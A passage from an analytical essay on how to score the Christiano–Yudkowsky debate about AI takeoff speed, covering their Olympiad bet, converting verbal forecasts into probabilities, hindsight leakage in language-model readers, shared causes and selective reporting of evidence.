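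Christiano had also said that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. So by his own account, the evidence for a hard takeoff is weaker than 2.3 to 1, though he never said how much weaker.

There is a further puzzle about why he thought the ratio would be so large. He listed several things that the bet hardly tested:

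- Deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.
- The habit of extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend in this area to extrapolate.
- Whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.
- Whether investors will pour money into economically important uses of AI before takeoff, because theorem proving isn't one.

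Christiano's claims that progress is continuous in crowded fields and that heavy investment will precede takeoff are close to the centre of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He thought a gold medal would show that takeoff depends more on "sociological facts and engineering effort" than on gradual scaling. If so, an ability might be within reach for years and then arrive quickly once somebody makes a serious attempt. A sudden success in a neglected field would be some evidence for that, but much weaker evidence that AI can also leap ahead in areas where many rich companies are already trying hard.

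By 2025 the field was no longer neglected. The gold medals came from general-purpose language models, the most crowded and expensive part of AI. Christiano had mostly worried about a more traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold, so the route to gold surprised him, though the bet didn't score this. His remark about neglected fields therefore fits the actual result less well than the one he had imagined. The medals could bear on continuity after all, if they were a break from language models' earlier progress.

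Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 results revealed little about what the new AI models could do. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems that the AI systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they missed was rated 50. Google had announced in May that a version of its model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national Olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Some publicly available models also did fairly well on the 2025 exam, and one solved problem 3, the hardest of the five, when given four attempts. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had included five problems rated 25 or lower. An exam with a problem rated 35 or 40 would have revealed more.

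Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each system could submit only one answer per problem, and all five of its proofs had to be free of gaps. Nobody could check the proofs automatically, because they were in ordinary language. But this looks more like an improvement on existing abilities than a jump to new ones. The silver medal a year earlier also makes the sequence look fairly gradual, though it doesn't clearly favour Christiano, because it resembles what both he and Yudkowsky described. Christiano had described an AI taking a lesser medal one year and trying again the next, while Yudkowsky had imagined a year of shocking headlines about theorem proving followed by gold in 2024.

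None of this reduces the one bit that Yudkowsky won from Christiano. Epoch AI asked what the medals added for someone who had followed AI mathematics until July 2025, whereas the bet compares forecasts from 2021 and 2022. By the time of the contest, Christiano already thought public progress had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations, so much of the surprise came before the medals. Anyone who had already moved towards Yudkowsky's view because of that progress would count some of the evidence twice by adding the whole bit. The lucky choice of problems doesn't cancel that bit either, since Christiano had allowed for an easy year in his 8% and Yudkowsky could have done the same.

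The evidence about takeoff is more vulnerable to Epoch AI's argument. Christiano's likelihood ratio of 2.3 was for a gold medal of any kind. He didn't yet know that the gold would come a year after a silver, on an unusually convenient set of problems, with the hardest one unsolved. Those details probably bring the ratio closer to 1, but nobody wrote down how likely they were under either kind of takeoff.

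## Reconstructing probabilities for a view that never stated them

Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave a probability for an AI winning Olympiad gold. But neither side gave probabilities for most of the events that people now cite as evidence about takeoff, so anyone who wants a likelihood ratio has to infer them from what each side wrote, bet or calculated beforehand.

Impressions are a poor guide to which view the evidence favours. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Zack Davis warned that judging afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record. He wrote that explaining why your view was less surprised is hardly more difficult than justifying the view itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, looked back at Yudkowsky's old disputes with Hanson and others and thought Yudkowsky's claims had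 aged better. Christiano reviewed the same disputes and agreed on some points, but thought that nine people taking over the world with AI seemed even more improbable now than it had then.

The table ranks seven more disciplined methods from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement based mainly on how much knowledge of the outcome could affect the probability each method produces.

| Method | What it gives | Usual bias | Refuse it when |
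|---|---|---|---|
| A bet that somebody accepted or declined | An upper or lower bound | Interest, publicity and distrust distort the odds | The two sides never agreed on terms |
| A quantitative model that the camp endorsed beforehand | A probability, or a date without one | Too confident, because the model itself may be wrong | The camp adopted it, or chose its units, afterwards |
| Independent readers of texts from before the event | An average and a spread | Towards the readers' own beliefs | Readers differ by 50 points or more |
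| A verbal statement and a standard scale | A range, often 20 points wide | Towards whatever the person converting it wants | The key word is "possible", "could" or "might" |
| Forecasts by a like-minded group at the time | A dated probability | Towards the group's typical member | The group formed around some other question |
| Language models reading the old texts | An average and a spread | Towards what happened | The training data covers the outcome |
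| The holder's own recollection | A single figure | Towards what happened | No earlier document supports it |

### Bets and models

Someone who risks $20 to win $80 on an event presumably thinks it at least 20% likely. Someone who declines the bet presumably thinks it less likely than that, but this inference is much weaker because people also turn down bets when they dislike gambling, distrust the resolution criteria or can't be bothered.

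Even an accepted bet is easy to misread. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky must return as $200 if the world hasn't ended by 2030. Cotra misread the odds as two to one and concluded that Yudkowsky saw a more than two-thirds chance of the world ending by then. Yudkowsky actually breaks even at a 50% chance if we ignore interest. If he could earn 5% a year on the money for ten years, the $200 would have a present value of only $123, and he would break even at 19%.

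Two bounds produce a useful likelihood ratio only if one is a lower bound and the other an upper bound. If one side must have thought an event at least 20% likely and the other at most 5%, the ratio is at least 4 to 1 in favour of the first side. If both figures are lower bounds, the ratio could be anything from 20 to 1 in favour of the first side to 5 to 1 against it.

A quantitative model can give a probability if it includes a spread of outcomes. Many trends that people cite in takeoff debates don't include one. In 2021 Christiano compared AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, with a 2014 graph on which Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year. He first put AlphaZero five or six years ahead of the trend. Then he switched to Elo ratings, which depend on wins and losses, and compared a gain of 3,200 points since 2012 with the usual 200 a year. That is 16 years of progress in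 five, and after some adjustments he settled on a lead of about ten years.

Yudkowsky worried that somebody might have picked handicap stones in hindsight because they made progress look smooth. That worry doesn't apply to the graph, which dates from before AlphaGo. But the choice between stones and Elo almost doubled the size of the surprise, and neither measure gives a probability. Christiano would have needed a record of how often such trends miss by ten years to work one out.

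### What "likely" and "possible" mean

Most people who have a view of takeoff have expressed it only in words. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "a serious possibility". Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35. The official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. If one side had used the phrase to predict an AI milestone, reading it as 80% instead of 20% would change the likelihood ratio by a factor of four, or two Bayes points.

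Kent and a colleague responded by drawing up a scale:

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

He treated "likely", "we believe" and "we estimate" as synonyms for "probable", and "unlikely" and "we doubt" as synonyms for "probably not". He reserved "possible", "could", "may" and "might" for events whose odds an analyst couldn't estimate. If one camp calls an event probable and the other says it probably won't happen, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 at the central values, but it could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.4 even if both camps use the scale faithfully.

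Takeoff writers never agreed to use Kent's scale, so it matters more what people mean by these expressions when they have no scale to follow. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, cite a 1982 study in which readings of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement on the average meaning of most of them. The exception was "possible", which some people put near zero and others near 50%, so Kent seems to have been right not to give it a number.

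Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 of these expressions to 19 language models and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally gave them higher probabilities. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Asking the models to explain their answers made each one more consistent but increased the disagreement between them.

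In their human figures, people's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%. Suppose people read "likely" as 70% and "unlikely" as 15%. Then "a jump is unlikely" means a 15% probability of a jump, while "it is likely that there will be no jump" means 30%. Even a faithful rephrasing can therefore double the probability, so the conversion should start from the author's exact words.

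### Readers who see only the old text

A partisan who converts a rival's words into probabilities will be tempted to choose the end of each plausible range that suits their own side. Lehner and colleagues avoided this by having outsiders do the conversion. They extracted 237 forecasts from 14 documents by American intelligence agencies and two private publishers, Stratfor and Jane's. Several readers independently wrote down the probability that the document implied for each forecast, setting aside their own opinions. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor those probabilities, judged which events had happened.

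The three readers who covered every document agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. But one gave an average probability of 71% and another 62%, so some readers interpret the forecasts as more confident than others do. When Lehner and colleagues grouped the forecasts by their inferred probability, the share that came true differed from that probability by 11 percentage points on average. Experts who state their own probabilities are about as accurate.

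Readers did most of their work after the events, so hindsight could have biased their assessments. To check this, Lehner and colleagues compared three documents that readers had assessed in advance with four similar ones that they had assessed years later. The later assessments were no more accurate, so knowledge of the outcomes doesn't seem to have inflated their accuracy. This is only modestly reassuring for takeoff, because a reader may easily have forgotten how a South African political dispute turned out in 2007, but anyone asked to interpret a 2015 essay on AI will remember ChatGPT.

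In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), each reader recorded their own probability for the event before reading a report. About 61% of the readings then leaned towards the reader's own belief, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased group. A reconstruction can check for this small bias by also recording readers' own probabilities first.

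They also found that readings differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers. Stastny and Lehner treat a wide spread as evidence that the report made no meaningful forecast. This is the best available rule for deciding when not to reconstruct a number. If one reader infers 20% from a passage and another infers 80%, reporting the average of 50% would attribute to the author a forecast they never made.

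The choice of passages also needs a rule. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that people who write test questions from old news will mostly ask about things that happened, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. Similarly, somebody who searches old essays for remarks about AlphaGo or GPT-3 will miss remarks about breakthroughs that never came. Lehner and colleagues dealt with this by extracting every unconditional forecast in a document, however vague.

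### Language models as readers

A language model could take just an afternoon to read everything both camps wrote, but different models give different numbers. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and uncertainty. The average correlation between two models' rankings was only 0.52. Precise instructions didn't help. When the task was to count specific words and divide by the length of the text, the correlation fell to 0.23.

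Averaging all seven models made the rankings reliable for ten of the 13 measures, but the actual scores reliable for only five. A likelihood ratio depends on the actual scores. If every model rates Christiano as more confident than Yudkowsky about some event, we may know which view the evidence favours but not how strongly.

Leakage is a worse problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that models learn from accounts written after an event as well as from news at the time. The internet contains many arguments about who foresaw GPT-3, and a model trained on them has already learned several verdicts. Petridis and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when they believed the statement attached to it. People do this too, but much less. A model whose training data includes AlphaGo's victory will therefore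 probably put too high a number on "likely" in a 2015 text about Go.

Telling a model to forget what happened doesn't fully remove its hindsight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without the instruction, the models did far better on questions whose answers were in their training data. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage overall, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, where famous events are common.

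One especially convincing comparison used questions about late 2024. A DeepSeek model whose training data covered that period had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, had 0.204 (lower is better). The two models performed similarly on questions that neither could have seen. Li and colleagues also could not detect the leakage by inspecting the models' written reasoning. Models trained to reason at length produced explanations that avoided later events 98.8% of the time, yet they had a larger unexplained advantage than the others.

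Li and colleagues tested forecasting. A model that only has to interpret somebody else's text might leak less, but that would need to be tested. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) suggests treating any question settled before the model's training cutoff as open to leakage.

The surest way to satisfy that rule is to use a model that never saw the later data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two suitable families, one with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022 and another from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes versions of the second family that can follow instructions, and compares them with ordinary models of one to three billion parameters. Models that small may struggle to follow a rambling argument that draws on both chimpanzees and GDP. Building better ones is expensive because each cutoff requires its own careful selection of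 text and its own training run, according to *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025).

Larger models with early cutoffs do exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1913. Its judgement of the takeoff debate would be impartial but uninformed. Adapting a modern model is no substitute. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) notes that other researchers have argued that neither prompting nor further training removes a modern model's anachronisms.

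For recent events, an easier option is to use OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested. Its training cutoff is June 2024, and anyone can download its weights. It can't have learned about the Olympiad gold medals of 2025, or even the silver of July 2024, so it could be used to interpret what people wrote about the Olympiad in 2021 without hindsight from those results.

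Any such model should work offline, from documents that a person has dated. *ForecastGym* (2026) found that later evidence got past the date filters of every search provider it tested. One filter blocked every result with a late date but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of the total. Even correctly dated results can reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article was old, but it was prominent because of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

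### Borrowed forecasts and memories

Forecasts that other people made at the time have real dates and numbers, but they may reflect a different view. A forecasting site such as Metaculus is an imperfect stand-in for the continuous view because, although its users tend to extrapolate trends, some of them expect a sudden takeoff. Greater accuracy would not make the site a better stand-in. Stastny and Lehner found that a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies came 11 points closer to the truth, on average, than the analysts' reports did, but someone reconstructing what the reports implied would still have to use the less accurate numbers.

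A forecast borrowed from other people is most useful when the holder of the view has endorsed it. Yudkowsky nearly did this for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. He said in 2021 that he hadn't bet against the expert forecasters, but "bet with them and then updated afterwards". He remembered them giving AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning, whereas the forecasting sites gave it about 65%. He may have had some other group in mind. On the logarithmic score, his view loses 2.3 bits for AlphaGo's win if the forecast was 20% and 0.6 bits if it was 65%, so the accuracy of his memory makes a difference of 1.7 bits.

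Lehner and colleagues predicted that outcomes would distort memory, so that a forecaster who had written "fair chance" would remember meaning a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't. Recollections deserve more trust when they hurt the person's own score, but they are most useful for finding documents. When Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether he was on record as predicting AlphaGo's success, Christiano searched his old comments for mentions of Go.

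### Averaging over the versions of a view

Even perfect records of what individuals thought don't settle what a broad view predicted. Suppose that a view has four equally plausible versions, and that they give an event probabilities of 80%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The view as a whole gave it

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 27.5%

If the event happens, a supporter who quotes the successful version's 80% overstates the view's support almost threefold. Against a rival view that assigned the event 20%, the correct likelihood ratio is 1.4, or about half a bit, but the supporter claims 4, or two bits.

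The average is necessary because anyone who held the view beforehand had to spread their confidence over all four versions. Without it, the supporter could quote a probability of 80% for the event if it happened and, from another version, 90% against it if it didn't, which add up to 170% instead of 100%. A good way to check a reconstruction is to ask what probability its author would have used if the outcome had been different.

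Yudkowsky's view of takeoff covers a wide range of timescales. Cotra recalled him saying that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman ability in two hours, or might take a couple of years if the process resembled scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano considered two hours out of the question. A two-hour transition would therefore be very strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but the number of Bayes points he earns should depend on how much probability he had put on it. If the transition takes two years instead, he can't claim that he expected that all along.

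The successful version deserves more credit than the others. In the example, its share of the view rises from 25% to 73%, and each of the others falls to 9%. The view's overall probability for the event depends heavily on the starting shares. If the successful version had started with a 50% share, that probability would have been 45%, and with a 10% share it would have been 17%. A fair reconstruction bases the starting shares on evidence from before the event, such as how many supporters held each version or how much space the view's main advocate gave it.

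### From a comment to a range: small teams and GPT-4

The 2022 disagreement between Christiano and Habryka about small teams goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a small group whose AI suddenly outgrows the rest of the world. Christiano wrote that it was "already not super plausible for 10 people to catch up". Habryka's "current guess" was that teams of about that size would keep advancing the frontier. Neither man gave a probability before the release of GPT-4, which had roughly 290 contributors, but both wrote enough for a reader to reconstruct one.

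The reconstruction begins with an event, and a reasonable choice is that more than 100 people build the next language model to take the lead. Someone defending Habryka might prefer a weaker test, such as whether small teams stay within a year of the frontier. He said after GPT-4 that he still expected them to, but using this test would mean choosing the event after the outcome.

Habryka called his prediction "my current guess". Kent classed "we believe" and "we estimate" with "probable", so 75% is a fair central reading, with a range of 63% to 87%. Habryka predicted that small teams would continue to push the frontier forward, which is a weaker claim than that one would build the next leading model. He had also written that a few large teams were making most of the current progress, which suggests that small teams would take the lead less than half the time even if his guess was right. For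 that case, the table uses 30%, with a range of 10% to 50%. It assumes that small teams never take the lead if his guess was wrong.

Christiano's "not super plausible" falls somewhere between Kent's two lowest categories. A central reading is 10%, but the categories together run from 2% to 40%. Each man's probability for a large team is whatever remains:

| | Central reading | Hostile to Habryka | Hostile to Christiano |
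|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's guess that small teams will keep leading | 75% | 87% | 63% |
| How often they would take the lead if so | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Habryka's probability for a large team | 78% | 57% | 94% |
| Christiano's probability for a large team | 90% | 98% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 for Christiano | 1.7 for Christiano | 1.6 for Habryka |

The last column can't be right, because it makes Habryka more confident than Christiano that a large team would win, and in their exchange he was less confident. His probability can't be higher than Christiano's, so the ratio can't favour him. That leaves between 0 and 0.8 bits in Christiano's favour, with a central value of 0.2.

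Habryka later recalled that he had expected huge teams to keep contributing too. Such a recollection would normally deserve little weight, but his 2022 comment about large teams supports it. Someone who ignored that comment could assume that small teams would take the lead 80% of the time, which would reduce Habryka's probability for a large team to 30% and raise Christiano's award to 1.7 bits.

The most damaging objection concerns how to count the team, not how to read the probability words. Christiano wrote that GPT-3's team was probably fewer than ten people, depending on how one counts the work on infrastructure, while Habryka put OpenAI at perhaps 60 people at the time. The 290 people named for GPT-4 include product managers and lawyers. A hostile reader could count GPT-4's team as narrowly as Christiano counted GPT-3's, arrive at fewer than 100 people, and conclude that the event never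 happened. On the central readings, the likelihood ratio would then be 22.5/10, or 1.2 bits in Habryka's favour.

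## Adding up evidence from several events

Yudkowsky earned one bit against Christiano when AI systems won Olympiad gold, and between a quarter of a bit and one bit when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. These can be added, for a total of 1.3 to 2 bits, only if the two events are independent under each man's view. That means someone who assumed the view was true would learn nothing about the second event from the first.

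When events are independent in this sense, their likelihood ratios multiply and their bits add. Otherwise, each side has to give a new probability for the second event, on the supposition that the first has happened:

P(E₁ and E₂ given A) / P(E₁ and E₂ given B) = [P(E₁ given A) / P(E₁ given B)] × [P(E₂ given A and E₁) / P(E₂ given B and E₁)]

A third event needs a probability given the first two, and so on. In practice, one can take the events in date order and estimate how probable each was under each view, given what was known just before it happened.

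Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky said how an Olympiad gold would change his forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose it would have raised Christiano's from one in three to 55% and Yudkowsky's from 65% to 75%. A proof would then add 0.4 bits in Yudkowsky's favour, instead of the almost one bit implied by their original forecasts. But Yudkowsky thought that fast progress made a proof before the end of the world less likely, and a gold medal in 2025 was a sign of fast progress. If the gold would have lowered his forecast to 50% while raising Christiano's to 55%, a proof would slightly favour Christiano. We need their actual conditional forecasts to calculate how much evidence the two events provide together.

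### Shared causes

Suppose that views A and B disagree about whether scaling keeps working, meaning that models keep improving as developers add computing power and data. A gives this a 60% chance and B gives it 30%. Any particular AI milestone has a 90% chance of success if scaling keeps working and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The probabilities of one success are

A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

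B: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

The ratio is 1.7 in favour of A. After a second success, somebody who multiplies will report 1.7 × 1.7, or 2.9. But the probabilities of both successes are

A: 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 49%

B: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 25%

and their ratio is only 1.96. The first success is good evidence that scaling works, so a supporter of A should then expect the second with a probability of 84%, and a supporter of B with 74%. The second success therefore adds a factor of just 1.15.

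| Successes | Ratio from multiplying | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.995 |
| 10 | 209 | 2.0 |

No number of successes can take the ratio past 2, because they can only show that scaling works, and A gave that twice the probability that B did. Multiplying the separate ratios for ten successes gives 7.7 bits of evidence, but the correct total is about one bit.

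Many AI milestones since 2019 probably share a cause in this way. Yudkowsky has credited Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with predicting that stacking more layers would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of ceasing to bring improvements. GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 were both tests of that one prediction. OpenAI then made Codex by training a GPT-3 model further on code. GPT-4, the systems that won Olympiad gold in 2025 and the Claude model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis are all large language models too. Anyone who treats these six as separate evidence that scaling works is mostly counting the same success six times.

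The Olympiad gold medals add some new evidence to the earlier successes, because scaling could have worked without producing a model that can write proofs. Christiano found GPT-3 unsurprising but still gave Olympiad gold only an 8% chance, so the earlier successes hadn't settled whether a model would win gold.

It is also unclear whether success through scaling favours Yudkowsky. In the 2021 conversation, Christiano and colleagues discussed the opposite case, in which progress from stacking layers stalls and a clever idea then makes something crazy happen. Christiano said this would generally be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. A long run of successes from scaling should therefore slightly favour Christiano, if it favours either of them, and the whole run should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

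Shared causes can also shrink Christiano's own awards. If a single breakthrough would set off all five events in his first batch, and nothing else would set off any of them, then five misses count as one and earn him a factor of 1.19 instead of 2.4.

Dependence between events can also make the evidence stronger than multiplying their separate ratios suggests. Suppose that a sudden jump in robotics has a 10% chance this year under both views, and so does a jump in drug design. Considered separately, neither jump favours either view. But suppose also that under the discontinuous view most such jumps come from general breakthroughs, so the pair has an 8% chance, while under the continuous view the jumps are unrelated, so the pair has a 1% chance. If both jumps happen, the ratio is 8 in favour of the discontinuous view.

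### Selective reporting

Suppose A gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance and B gives each 40%. Each event that happens favours A by a factor of 1.5, and each one that doesn't favours B by the same factor. If five happen, the combined likelihood ratio is 1. But an advocate for A can list only the five that happened and claim a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, without saying anything false. An advocate for B can do the same with the other five.

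LessWrong's *filtered evidence* uses that name for evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with even odds between the two. Somebody tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Each head is worth one bit, so the coin seems to favour heads by 8 to 1. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability "could be almost anything", because it depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to report. Three possible rules give very different odds:

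| How the speaker chose | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked tosses 4, 6 and 9 beforehand and would have reported any result | 8 to 1 |
| Reports three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 |
| Reports every head | 1 to 16 |

In the last case the other seven tosses must have been tails, so a report that mentions only heads is strong evidence for tails.

The event that belongs in the likelihood ratio is therefore "an advocate reported this", and the ratio is

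P(the advocate reports E given A) / P(the advocate reports E given B)

Suppose an advocate will list five successes whenever at least five of the ten events happen. That will be possible 83% of the time if A is right and 37% of the time if B is, so the list favours A by a factor of 2.3, not 7.6. If the advocate has twenty events to choose from, it will be possible almost 100% of the time if A is right and 95% of the time if B is, and the factor falls to 1.05.

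In arguments about takeoff, nobody knows how many events the advocate had to choose from. One reader of Yudkowsky's comments on *Takeoff Speeds* counted eight examples of abrupt change: humans overtaking chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, transformers, Google's AI chips and GPT-3. Christiano disputed several of them. Even if all eight were abrupt, history contains so many inventions that someone could probably have found eight abrupt ones whichever view was correct.

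The research group AI Impacts tried to avoid cherry-picking by surveying many technologies, including ships and bridges, for large jumps. Cotra described the aim as finding out how often someone greatly improves a technology that people are already putting a lot of resources into. Such a survey is much harder to cherry-pick, but Yudkowsky didn't think bridge lengths had anything to do with AI. A fair sample that includes only relevant events may have to be small.

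In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky said that during a one-sided argument, a listener's belief should rise with each point the advocate makes, then drop suddenly when the advocate says "Therefore", because that rules out any further points. The odds for the ten events follow this pattern if the listener knows that the advocate will name every success. At the fifth success, the odds on A reach 2.3 to 1, since at least five events must have happened. When the advocate stops there, the odds fall back to even, since exactly five did.

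Hanson commented on the same essay that we really want to know which filters are typical in each area of life. In forecasting arguments, a common filter is that people forget the misses. The comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* contain a good example. In April 2022, a Metaculus forecast for the arrival of advanced AI had just moved five years closer, and Yudkowsky asked on Twitter whether it would be saner to forecast where that forecast would stand in three years. Within a month it moved about as far again, and he claimed a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". Someone replied that if the forecast hadn't moved, he could have said he was only asking a question, and that more likely everyone would have forgotten the tweet.

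Another commenter would have given an 80% chance to a five-year drop at some point in the next three years. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of such a drop, it would have favoured him over that commenter by a factor of only 1.25. Metaculus's median for general AI later went from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022, and then back to 2038. People who expected AI to arrive late could therefore also have pointed to a move that seemed to support their view.

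One remedy is to hear from both sides. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* compares this with a court, where either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece of evidence. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's track record, for example, one commenter recalled that he had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market hit its low for the year. Another pointed to a registry of bets that listed two losses for him and no wins. Either fact alone would have been misleading. But two advocates have no reason to mention evidence for a third view, and according to the essay, real problems often have more than two sides.

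The essay also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who has followed the takeoff debate for years already knows the best examples for their own side, so Yudkowsky hides little from them by choosing AlphaGo. They still have to judge how much AlphaGo should count as evidence. An advocate's concessions deserve more weight than the examples they choose. Christiano volunteered that the transformer's large gains and AlphaFold were evidence against his view, though he thought there were many other data points.

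### Choosing a result after seeing the data

Some statisticians might object that selection shouldn't matter to a Bayesian. Senn (2008) discusses a paradox that the statistician Philip Dawid described in 1994. When a researcher looks through a dataset and picks out one result for closer study, frequentists generally adjust their analysis for how the researcher picked it. Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian's conclusion is the same whether the researcher picked the result before or after looking, because it already takes all the data into account.

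The paradox applies only to people who have all the data, so it doesn't justify taking the advocate's list at face value. Someone who knows how all ten events turned out gets a ratio of 1, however much attention they pay to the five successes. But someone who has heard only about the successes has to allow for how the advocate chose them. Dawid and J. M. Dickey had addressed that situation in *Likelihood and Bayesian Inference from Selectively Reported Data* (1977).

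Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains the puzzle by asking what a prior distribution is. It has to be the distribution you would bet with when you set it, and later data can't change what the prior was. The probabilities in a likelihood ratio should meet the same standard. If someone sees that GPT-3 was a striking success and only then decides how likely each view had made it, they are no longer using numbers that anybody would have bet on in 2019.

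### A list fixed in advance

Selective reporting stops being a problem if both sides agree on ten events before any of them resolves, and then publish all ten results. The chance of reporting each result is then 100% under both views, so it cancels out of the ratio. One side can choose all the events, as long as it chooses them before the outcomes are known and the other side gives its own probabilities. But neither side may drop an event later because the result was embarrassing or the wording turned out to be poor.

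Christiano hoped to make a portfolio of bets. Besides his batches of unlikely events, he offered bets on whether measurable trends would break, where AI profits would come from, how quickly spending and laboratories would grow, and how much of the progress would come from DeepMind. A wide range of subjects makes it less likely that one cause will decide all the bets, though spending and profits would probably still rise together.

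Cotra's proposed bet on a basket of performance measures dealt with shared causes more directly. Each side would give one probability that more than a certain number of the measures break above their trends, so it would have to allow for the chance that several break together. Suppose there are ten measures, that one side gives each a 20% chance of breaking and the other gives each 5%, and that the bet is on three or more:

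| How the measures behave | First side | Second side | Ratio if three or more break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 32% | 1.2% | 28 |
| All break or none do | 20% | 5% | 4 |

Two people can't tell whether they are betting on 28 or 4 unless they state a probability for the whole basket of measures, not just for each single measure.

Yudkowsky said the disagreement would be easier to see in portfolios of benchmarks than in single ones, though he was nervous about how Christiano would define a "break". He expected any one benchmark to stay on trend, partly because developers would aim for good scores even after those scores no longer reflected the ability they were supposed to measure. He thought people's own sense of a model's intelligence would be harder to game, but also much harder to bet on.

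### Why so few bets were made

By the end of the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky had found only one early sign that would favour each side. Large increases in GDP would favour Christiano's view, and a quick Olympiad win would favour Yudkowsky's. He called this a "pretty bare portfolio". The two bet only on the Olympiad. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he would have liked more disagreements about more central topics, and that he expected the result to be "mostly noise". This is consistent with the bet yielding about 0.05 bits of evidence on average.

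Christiano couldn't clearly explain why the two of them didn't agree on more, but he thought there was a good chance that both would end up worse off socially for trying. Someone who forecasts quickly knows there are probably good objections they haven't noticed. It is also easier to taunt someone over a mistake than to gloat about a win, so even two equally good forecasters can both lose standing.

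The registry of Yudkowsky's bets lists two losses and no wins. People who repeat this record tend to leave out the odds, which makes it sound worse. In one of the lost bets, he had staked 1 to win 20. That bet was worth making if he thought he had more than a 5% chance of winning, and he would normally expect to lose it.

Christiano's remaining reason was "all kinds of adverse selection", which he didn't explain. One kind occurs when an opponent can choose which forecasts to bet against. Suppose a forecaster gives twenty events a 5% chance each, when sixteen of them really have a 1.25% chance and four have a 20% chance. On average, one of the twenty will happen, as the forecaster expects. But an opponent who spots the four weak forecasts will bet only on those. The chance that at least one of the four happens is 59%, compared with the 19% implied by the forecaster's numbers. The forecaster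 will often look foolish, even though the list as a whole was well calibrated. Christiano's hasty 4% for Olympiad gold was a weak forecast of this kind.

Other obstacles are more ordinary. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, its author noted that the two sides must agree on criteria that are relevant and clear, settle the odds and the stake, accept the risk of some humiliation, and trust each other to pay.

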